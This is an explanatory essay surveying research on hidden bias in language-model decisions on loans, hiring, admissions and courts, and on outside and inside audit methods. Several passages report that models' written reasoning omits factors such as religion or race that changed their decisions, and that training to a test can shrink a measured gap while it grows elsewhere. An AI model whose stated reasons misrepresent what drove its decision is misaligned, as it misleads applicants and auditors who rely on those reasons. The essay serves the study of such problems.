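Some language models make the decision themselves and write out their reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it is another output of the model and may not match what drove the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported that chains of thought can misrepresent the reasons for a model's answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor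 that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues built an automated search for "unverbalised biases", factors that change a model's decisions but are missing from the reasons it gives. The search doesn't need access to the model's internals. They tested it on seven models released in 2025 and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans, and admitting students to a university.

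The search starts with 30 varied applications from each task. A language model reads them, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or the tone of the writing. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that factor. A further check discards factors whose paired versions differ in other ways. The researchers then drop any factor that the model being tested already cites in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary responses.

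The model then decides on both versions of many applications. Pairs with the same decision reveal no effect, so the researchers count only the pairs where the decision flips. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and c the number in which it approves only the second. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be roughly equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

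(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose 2,500 loan applications produce 350 flips, of which 221 favour applicants from a minority religion and 129 favour the majority. The difference is 92, or 3.7 per cent of all applications. The test value is 92² ÷ 350 = 24, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a million tries. The researchers demand stronger evidence as they test more factors, because with enough factors some will look significant by chance.

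Finally, another language model reads the responses behind the flipped decisions. If more than 30 per cent of them cite the factor, the researchers do not count it as unverbalised. Even a statement that the factor is irrelevant counts as citing it. This model agreed with human readers on 84 per cent of 100 examples, and its mistakes mostly led it to discard genuine findings. The researchers also tested the search by instructing a model to apply 40 secret biases, and it found 34 of them.

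The counts in the loan example are invented, but they fit a real result. Naming a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications, yet only 12.4 per cent of the responses whose decision flipped cited religion. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religion. One response refused the loan, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and the other approved it, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Either response would look like ordinary lending judgement to someone who saw only that one.

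The table gives this result and five others from Arcuschin and colleagues.

| Model | Decision | Version favoured | Gain in approvals (points) | Applications tested | Factor cited when decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Minority religion | 3.7 | 2,500 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1,490 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | University | Female applicant | 4.3 | 1,290 | 10.9% |
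| QwQ-32B | Job interview | Spanish speaker | 4.0 | 1,175 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Formal writing | 4.4 | 1,490 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Loan | Flawless English | 3.5 | 2,191 | 1.0% |

Many of the biases favoured groups that have historically faced discrimination. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Across all three tasks, every gender effect that the models did not mention favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The language effects could still disadvantage some of the same people, since applicants who wrote informally or made grammatical mistakes did worse in loan decisions.

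Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, without judging whether a given shift is unfair. A preference for one religion in lending is hard to defend, while some jobs could justify preferring Spanish speakers. This job description, however, had no language requirement. In a small follow-up on four other models, Spanish had a larger effect than French or German in each model, which suggests that the models may be responding partly to ethnicity.

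The study is convincing evidence that written reasoning can omit something that affected the decision, but much weaker evidence of how often this harms real applicants. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and some were odd, such as one from a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. Few real loan applications mention religion. The search can find only the biases that a language model proposes, and newer models may behave differently.

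It also deliberately leaves out biases that models' responses mention openly, some of which are large. In a follow-up hiring test, better English raised a model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but 79 per cent of the responses mentioned it as a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes as a point in their favour and sometimes as irrelevant. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore expose some biases, but if the reasoning doesn't mention race or religion, that is not evidence that they had no effect.

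An applicant could not tell whether bias played a part even if she saw both versions of her own decision. In the invented loan example, 129 pairs flipped against the overall trend. The models in the study also answered with some randomness, so the same application could get a different decision on a second try. A single flipped pair might result from bias or from chance, and only the imbalance across hundreds of pairs can distinguish the two.

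### What reasons are good for

Explanations still give people something to check. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and none of these requires proof of group bias. The US sample form for credit refusals includes reasons such as "unable to verify income" and "no credit file". Someone given either reason knows which information to check for mistakes and can send in any missing documents.

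An appeal can succeed on such grounds even when bias contributed to the refusal. In another of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan tests, the applicant was a janitor with an unusually high stated income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the figure as possible fraud and refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, but treated it as a strong income and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. A real applicant who read the refusal could send his payslips and perhaps have it reversed without learning that the model had accepted the same figure from someone else.

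## What can tests from outside find, and what do they miss?

A tester who can submit applications to a model can send it thousands of copies of the same application, changing one detail each time. Nobody could do this with a human manager, who would remember the earlier applications and soon guess the purpose of the test. Outside testing can therefore reveal biases in a model that would be almost impossible to prove in a person. But it can reveal only the biases that the tester thought to look for and could test by changing the input.

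### Why a model is easier to question than a manager

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. In a discrimination case, a court has to work out what rule the employer applied and why. The manager who made the decision may lie, or may not know her own reasons, because people make many choices automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. A complex model is also hard to understand, but experts can change an applicant's details and run it again to see whether the result changes.

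Investigators who have the model and its records can check which data the developer used and which outcome the developer chose to predict. This helps them find the cause of a gap between groups. Suppose a model recommends fewer women than men for sales jobs. It might use sex directly, predict an outcome that puts women at a disadvantage, or lack an input that would show women's strengths. The applicants might also have had unequal opportunities earlier in life. These causes are hard to separate when a manager makes the decision, but with a model, investigators can examine them one at a time.

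Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument on the condition that developers store every component of a model, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Outside access alone meets only part of this condition. The argument also applies best to screening tools that developers train to predict a single outcome, such as sales revenue. If an employer asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, a court would have no such outcome to question and would have to rely more on running the model.

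*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains why other evidence cannot replace querying a model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the network's design, its starting weights and other settings. An auditor who sees only the data or the training procedure can spot warning signs but can't tell how the finished model behaves. By querying the finished model, an auditor can test it before anyone uses it, including on cases that have not yet come up. The auditor can reuse the test if the developer replaces the model with one that takes the same kind of input. To test a firm's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a pile of applications and trust them to decide as they normally would.

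Query results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor tests the version the company uses, with the same instructions and the same format. Studies of dialect have found that the format can change the result. The paper also says the match is guaranteed, which is too strong. It accepts that queries reveal nothing about the developers' intent, which often matters in US law.

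### What a paired test holds fixed

The landlord studies that inspired algorithm audits used paired tests, in which two cases differ in only one trait. If nothing else differs, a consistent gap in the decisions must come from that trait. Economists have also used paired tests on employers. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls for interview than equivalent CVs with Black-sounding names (described in Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

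A model can pass this test and still put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. In the 1950s, the Duke Power Company in the US began to require a high-school diploma for promotion. This shut out most of its Black employees, and in 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A paired test would have found no difference, because the rule did not use race. A Black employee and a white employee with the same level of schooling would both be eligible or both be ineligible.

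Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, use the Duke Power case to introduce a different measure. They estimate from past records how strong the grounds were for each decision, then compare groups among people for whom the grounds were equally strong. They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, where the purpose of a frisk was to find weapons. The table shows how much the gap between groups depended on what they held fixed.

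| People compared | How much more often police frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones |
|---|---|
| Everyone stopped | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| People with the same recorded details | 3 to 4 points |
| People equally likely to have a weapon | About 15 points |

The middle comparison understates the problem because everything an officer wrote down counts as a fair reason. For instance, officers often recorded "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. A paired test that changes only race has the same flaw, since all the other inputs count as legitimate. To do better, an auditor needs to know outcomes, such as who had a weapon or who repaid a loan, and can't get them by querying the model. Even the police knew who had a weapon only among the people they frisked, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate the risk for everyone else. The gap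 remained large when they allowed for substantial errors in those estimates.

A test can also miss a bias that depends on details the tester keeps fixed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that most hiring audits vary the candidate but not the job advert. They varied both, and asked six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they recommended a job to a candidate. Adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style" lowered the scores of candidates labelled as Black, Asian or Hispanic. An auditor who used an advert with inclusive wording could have missed much of this effect.

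Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, but this result is harder to interpret because the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from "Patient Care Coordinator" to "Senior Sales Strategist". In the race experiment, both adverts in each pair had the same title.

Testers cannot try every combination of details. Even if an advert and a CV contain only 20 details between them, each with two possible forms, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, versions to test. Software can propose traits to vary, as it did in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, but the tester still has to express each trait in an input without changing anything else. This is fairly easy for a name and much harder for a way of writing.

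### Judging a dialect without naming its speakers

In the matched-guise test, a linguistic method that dates from 1960, people hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called their version matched-guise probing.

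They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or another adjective. Race never appeared in the text. For each adjective, they then calculated

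association = average over all pairs of log (probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the first version and 1 per cent after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An average above zero means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models. When they asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in the dialect, the strongest were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". An auditor who tested for racial bias only by naming the group would have missed these negative associations.

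The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence the models received was a tweet, presented as something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. A real court would not decide a case on a tweet alone, so these figures are evidence that dialect can affect a model's decision, but they cannot be used to predict the size of the effect in a real case.

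To check whether the models were marking down any unusual text, the researchers tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with errors added. They found that neither explained the result. They also repeated every test with several versions of the prompt, because a small change in wording can shift a model's answers unpredictably.

Human feedback seems to have improved the models' descriptions of African Americans only when the group was named. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, and rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When African Americans were named, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the models were instead given text in African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues say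 that this training teaches models to mask their racism. They also give a simpler explanation, that developers were looking for open racism and took no steps against prejudice about dialect. The comparison involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

Not every model praises the group while judging its dialect harshly. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method on other models, and all of them linked African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. The full method also needs the probability a model assigns to each adjective, which testers can't always get. OpenAI's restrictions often prevented Hofmann's team from getting it for every adjective with GPT-4.

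### Separate ratings and side-by-side ratings

Hofmann's team showed the models one text at a time, but an employer who uses a model to rank candidates may show it several at once. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested both arrangements in 2026 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini.

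The researchers measured each gap with Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the two scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three scored the standard English versions as more articulate, with d between about 0.59 and 0.69. For determination, d was below 0.2 in every model.

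Most of the gaps grew when the models rated the two texts side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by an average of 52 per cent and were large for every trait except determination. It gave the standard English tweets an average of 3.31 for being articulate and the African American English tweets 1.83, although the tweets in each pair had the same meaning. An auditor who tested this model one text at a time would underestimate its bias in a system that ranks people.

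The other models fit the pattern less well. GPT-4.0-mini rated the standard English tweets more incoherent on average, 2.80 against 2.22, the reverse of the other two models. Two more versions of Llama leaned the same way as Llama 3.1, but comparison did not consistently increase their bias.

The Llama 3.1 results are the least reliable. When the researchers repeated a question five times, the model's scores often changed. The model also refused to rate about 40 per cent of tweets shown separately but only 11 per cent of pairs. The researchers left refusals out of the analysis, so the separate and side-by-side results are partly based on different tweets.

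The study also found that labelling each tweet with its dialect often widened the gap in side-by-side ratings, and presented this as contrary to Hofmann's results. Both findings can be true, because Hofmann's team named African Americans in prompts that contained no dialect, while the newer study added a label to text already in the dialect. A model might well describe a group favourably and still rate a tweet lower when it carries the dialect label.

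### Two ways to signal who is writing

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, respond when users state an identity and when they write in a dialect. They gave the models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity and wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

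Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. The two prompts differed by a single word, so the gap is good evidence that the stated race affected the model's response. Qwen never refused. When the request was in African American English and did not state the user's identity, Gemma's refusals fell to nearly the level for standard English.

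Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that dialect does not, but their count of refusals only weakly supports this. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 38 were on policy grounds, and white users received more of those than any other group. In the rest, the model failed to complete the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt, which seems more like confusion about the request than caution about the topic.

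The comparison between stated identity and dialect is also less controlled than the one between stated races. The dialect prompts left out both the user's race and his job, and they used only one wording for each dialect. The request in African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers based it on published descriptions of the dialect rather than asking native speakers to write it. A different wording in the same dialect might have produced a different result.

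### When the translation changes the meaning

Most paired tests of dialect depend on translation, which can alter a text's tone as well as its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tried to separate the two effects. The researchers used a language model to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and back again. They asked six open models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. They kept only tweets for which a model gave the same answer to the original and the twice-translated version. Three native speakers also checked a sample, and the researchers left out any that did not sound natural after both translations.

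Among the remaining tweets, any disagreement between a model's results for the dialect and standard English versions is more likely to come from the dialect than from translation errors. Limiting the comparison to these tweets raised agreement only slightly, from 84.9 to 86.6 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and from 46.8 to 52.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Translation errors therefore seem to explain little of the disagreement.

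Dialect may not explain all the rest, however. Llama gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 27.8 per cent of the time, and a model this inconsistent will sometimes change its label by chance. Gemma's results are easier to attribute to dialect because its labels were much more consistent.

The researchers also gave the models the start of a tweet and asked them to choose between two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, most models chose the standard English ending more often, even when the tweet began in African American English. Phi-4 chose it 59.9 per cent of the time.

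Two models did not fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 chose each ending about half the time, and Gemma chose the one in African American English 63.4 per cent of the time. But on a separate set of 2,000 pairs, Gemma chose it 42.9 per cent of the time. A result that changes this much between samples is weak evidence that a model is biased or unbiased.

The table lists the models in the four main dialect studies and a result in each that did not fit its overall pattern.

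| Study | Models tested | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | One version of T5 did not follow the pattern for death sentences |
| *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.0-mini, two other Llama versions | Comparison did not consistently increase bias in the two other Llama versions |
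| Haq and Saldías | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen never refused |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 did not favour standard English endings in the main test |

None of the four studies tested any of the leading commercial models of late 2026. The three from 2026 mostly used open models that researchers could run themselves, and the newest model Hofmann tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Together, the studies are strong evidence that dialect has affected many models from several companies. They don't show how large the effect is in a current product, but an employer could find out by running the same tests on it.

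### Training to the test

Once developers know what a test measures, they can train a model to do well on it. In a small example from the side-by-side study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give African American English versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions. The model rated each tweet separately throughout training. The researchers then tested it on about 170 pairs it had not seen in training.

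The training reduced the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. For laziness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, the gap narrowed in the separate ratings but widened in the side-by-side ones. Some of the side-by-side changes may be noise, because many were small and this model's scores were already unstable. Even so, an auditor who repeated only the separate ratings would have recorded an improvement on those three traits.

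The researchers also tried adding the instruction "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation" to the prompt. This sometimes reduced the gap more than the training did, but the results varied with the wording and between runs. An employer that relies on such an instruction would therefore have to test the exact prompt it uses and retest it after any change.

Auditors can make it harder for developers to train a model to pass their tests by keeping some test cases secret and varying the wording and format. But new test cases built around the same trait will still miss a bias that nobody has thought of. Before 2024, researchers had tested many language models for racism by naming racial groups in prompts. New prompts of that kind would not have revealed GPT-4's associations with African American English.

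## What does looking inside the model add?

An auditor with access to a model's internals can check whether it represents a trait such as race, and can strengthen or weaken that representation without rewriting the application. Researchers have found biases this way that ordinary outside tests missed, but the size of those biases depends heavily on how they are measured.

### The argument for inside access

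Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's outputs can try so few of the possible inputs that even a thousand unbiased pairs of answers cannot rule out a bias. These auditors also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter the developer applied to the model's output.

An auditor with inside access can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. She can calculate how a slight change in each internal number would change the output, and software can use those calculations to guide the search. She can train the model a little further to see whether a behaviour the developer tried to remove comes back. She can also study the activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

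Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for flattery. If she could also see the model's activations, she could train a simple classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones by those activations. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any collection of conversations.

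An auditor checking for bias will seldom get such a reassuring result, since even a writer's dialect is easy to detect in a model's internal values, as Elle found. The auditor then has to find out whether the trait affects the decision, for example by changing the trait inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They also say that deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but does not guarantee one. The simulations by Goyal, Cen and Ho, which favoured extra queries over deeper access, are only weak evidence against this, because those auditors already knew which gap to look for. The argument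 for inside access applies better to large models and to failures that nobody has yet managed to trigger.

### Moving an application along a direction

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) sets out a procedure for a bias audit of this kind, which Casper and colleagues did not do. The method treats the activations in one layer, a list of several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A steering vector is a direction in this space that represents a concept, such as gender.

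To find the direction for gender, the researchers ran each model on heavily gendered sentences and measured how far each one shifted the model's predictions towards feminine or masculine words. They then averaged the activations, giving more weight to sentences that caused larger shifts, and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. They repeated this for every layer, kept the direction from the layer where it worked best, and scaled it so that −1 and 1 roughly matched the masculine and feminine ends of the model's range.

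Next they took loan applications that did not state the applicant's gender. An application can still hint at it, so they removed whatever position each one already had along the direction. This put all the applications at the same neutral point. They then moved each one by a chosen amount, λ:

h′ = h − (ρ × u) + (λ × v)

Here h stands for the original activations, u is the direction with a length of one, ρ is how far h already lies along u, and v is the scaled direction. The researchers varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gave them 11 versions of every application, and ran the rest of the model's computation from each. They then fitted a straight line to the results and used its slope as the sensitivity score.

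Suppose a model gives an applicant a 45 per cent chance of being a bad credit risk when λ is −1, 40 per cent at the neutral point and 35 per cent when λ is 1. The slope is (35 − 45) ÷ 2 = −5 percentage points for each unit of λ. A model that ignored gender would have a slope of zero, and the auditor has to decide how large a departure from zero is acceptable.

Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks. In the first, adapted from the imaginary trials by Hofmann's team, a model judged a defendant from one utterance. The credit task used 1,000 real applicant profiles from southern Germany, each with 20 facts about the person. For university admissions, the model saw a first name, a grade average, and the numbers of activities and strong recommendation letters. In the medical task, the model answered exam questions about patients, and the researchers compared its accuracy for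 different groups. They tested three general-purpose open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and similar-sized models adapted for law, finance and medicine.

On admissions and medicine, both the inside method and ordinary paired tests mostly found differences of less than 1 point. This is reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless. On credit, both methods found that Llama 3.1 rated men as worse risks than women, but the inside method found a much larger gap. When the researchers changed the stated gender in the text, the model's average probability of a bad rating was only 0.7 points higher for men. The inside score was −5.1, where a negative score means that the model rated men as worse risks.

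These two figures use different scales. The outside figure compares men with women directly. The inside score is the change for one unit of λ, and the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart, so the full difference would be about 10 points. But those ends represent very strong signals of gender, and an ordinary loan application may contain nothing that strong.

### One model and four different answers

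The results for convictions disagree even more. The researchers made two outside comparisons, one using utterances in African American English and standard English, and one naming the speaker as Black or white. They also made one race vector from pairs of texts in the two dialects, including machine translations from the reward-model study by Mire and colleagues, and another from texts that people wrote both as themselves and as if they were someone of another race. In the table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

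| Model | Outside, dialect changed | Outside, race named | Inside, dialect vector | Inside, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B (legal model) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

An auditor who named the defendant's race would conclude that all four models favoured Black defendants, while one who used the inside method would conclude the opposite. Cyberey and colleagues take this as a sign that outside tests are unreliable. They point out that the results of outside tests change with the wording, while the two vectors always agree on the direction of the bias in this task.

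The conflicting outside results may also be accurate measurements of two different responses. Hofmann's team found that a model can describe African Americans favourably when a prompt names them and still judge their dialect harshly. An auditor would want to know about both responses, but a single score taken from inside the model would hide the difference. A court would see one response if it gave the model a defendant's race, and might see the other if it gave the model only a transcript.

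The vector behind Saul-7B's score of 19.7 came from dialect, so it may carry slang or informality as well as race. With the other vector, the score fell to 4.6. The researchers point out that for this model the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains much of the gap. For the other three models, the two vectors gave scores within about half a point of each other. Saul-7B does seem to convict more readily as its internal signal for Black speakers grows, but 19.7 is not a reliable measure of its racial bias.

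### Do inside scores predict what happens to applicants?

To check their credit results, Cyberey and colleagues added names to the 1,000 loan applications without stating a gender. The names came from US birth records, which show the share of girls among babies given each name. In all four models, names with a higher share of girls lay further towards the feminine end of the gender vector, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82, so the vector does capture information about gender.

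Adding names also revealed a bias that stating the applicant's gender had not. With only the most strongly male and female names, Llama 3.1 rated men as worse risks by 4.3 points, close to the inside score of 5.1. But the gap fell to 1.3 points when the researchers included every name that is at least 90 per cent male or female, a group that covers most people's names. The inside score also covers only half the distance between the two ends, so the 4.3-point gap matches it less closely than it appears to.

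The finance model gives better support for the method. The inside score predicted that the model would rate men as worse risks. It rated women as slightly worse risks when the application stated their gender, but rated men as worse risks when the researchers used names to indicate gender.

They also checked whether pushing the model along the gender direction disturbed its use of other facts. For each fact, such as credit history or time in a job, they calculated how much of the variation in the model's ratings it explained:

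share = variance of the average rating across that fact's values ÷ total variance of the ratings

For the five most influential facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. So in this task, steering isolated gender better than rewriting the applications did. The conviction scores had no such check, and one would have been hard to do because the utterance was the only evidence.

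These results are evidence that a score taken from inside the model can predict how it will respond to strong cues in a text. Every decision was simulated, so the results do not show harm to real borrowers or defendants. An auditor who finds a high score has good reason to look for ordinary inputs that produce the same effect. If she finds none, the model may depend on gender in a way that rarely matters in practice.

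### Editing bias out of hiring decisions

If race affects a decision through a direction in the activations, a developer could remove that influence while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with four open models that screened CVs.

The researchers first showed how easily tests from outside a model can miss bias. When the models assessed CVs with names that suggested race and gender, and the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates, even with the same instruction in place. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and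 Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text were the cause, but deleting the phrases left the gap about the same size. None of the reasoning they checked mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing the name had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

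To remove the gap, the researchers calculated the average activations for Black and white people, and for men and women, in a separate set of invented scenarios. The difference between two averages gave them a direction, u. They then moved every case to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v stands for the activations, v · u is their position along the direction, and b is the midpoint. The formula is similar to the steering formula, except that it holds every case at the midpoint. The researchers applied it in every layer and at every piece of text.

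The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was whether the CV listed a college with mostly Black students, such as Howard or Morehouse, or one such as Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had built the direction from other data, without using colleges, so this is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, which deleting the name from a CV would not have prevented.

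The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. A cruder version, which deleted the direction, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Earlier work was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan removed about half of the racial bias in two small models, and that their edit did not work well on prompts with a different layout.

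The study leaves out much of real hiring. Its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and it covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Employers who use a commercial model could not make the edit themselves, because they have no access to its activations.

The edit also addresses only one kind of discrimination. It makes a model treat two versions of the same CV alike, which is what a paired test measures. It would not remove an unnecessary requirement like Duke Power's diploma.

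### Race in hospital notes

Steering vectors and edits require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this need. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea, so a researcher can see which ideas are active.

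In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a set of about 16,000 features for two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran the models on discharge summaries for Black and white hospital patients and looked for the features that best predicted race. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. In each model, the best predictor was a feature that responded to words such as "African American". In random pairs of one Black and one white patient, the larger model's feature was stronger for the Black patient 72 per cent of the time.

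The feature in the smaller model also responded to gunshot wounds, cocaine use, incarceration and fights with the police, and the researchers saw similar associations in the larger model. An auditor could not have discovered this from the feature's existing label. Other labels were wrong for medical text. One feature that responded to heart-valve replacements had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because the labelers had used general text.

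Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the "Black" feature and asked the models whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

The direction of this effect is more informative than its size, because the researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers each strength produced. The feature also responds to violence, so strengthening it may have added the idea of violence along with the idea of a Black patient. That mixture may itself be the stereotype, or it may partly result from how the autoencoder divides up the activations. The same doubt applies to Saul-7B's race vector, which could include ideas related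 to crime.

Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients who abused cocaine, 88 per cent of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64 per cent, and removing the feature reduced it to 46 per cent.

In more realistic tasks, the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of a condition, or decided whether to give pain relief. Adding the patient's race shifted the answers in all five tests, though in one the shift favoured Black patients. Removing every race feature the researchers had found, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3 per cent. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, the instruction made the models overcorrect.

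Karvonen and Marks found that editing worked where instructions failed, and Ahsan and Wallace found nearly the reverse. This could be because Karvonen and Marks moved activations along a whole direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a handful of features, mostly in a single layer. Medical notes may also be harder to work with. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across many clinical concepts in these tasks, so no small set of features contains it. If so, removing all of it would also remove information a doctor needs. Developers face the same problem when they try to delete proxies from ordinary data.

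### What the tools cannot yet do

Methods that look inside a model can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The scientists had made so many comparisons that some were bound to give positive results by chance.

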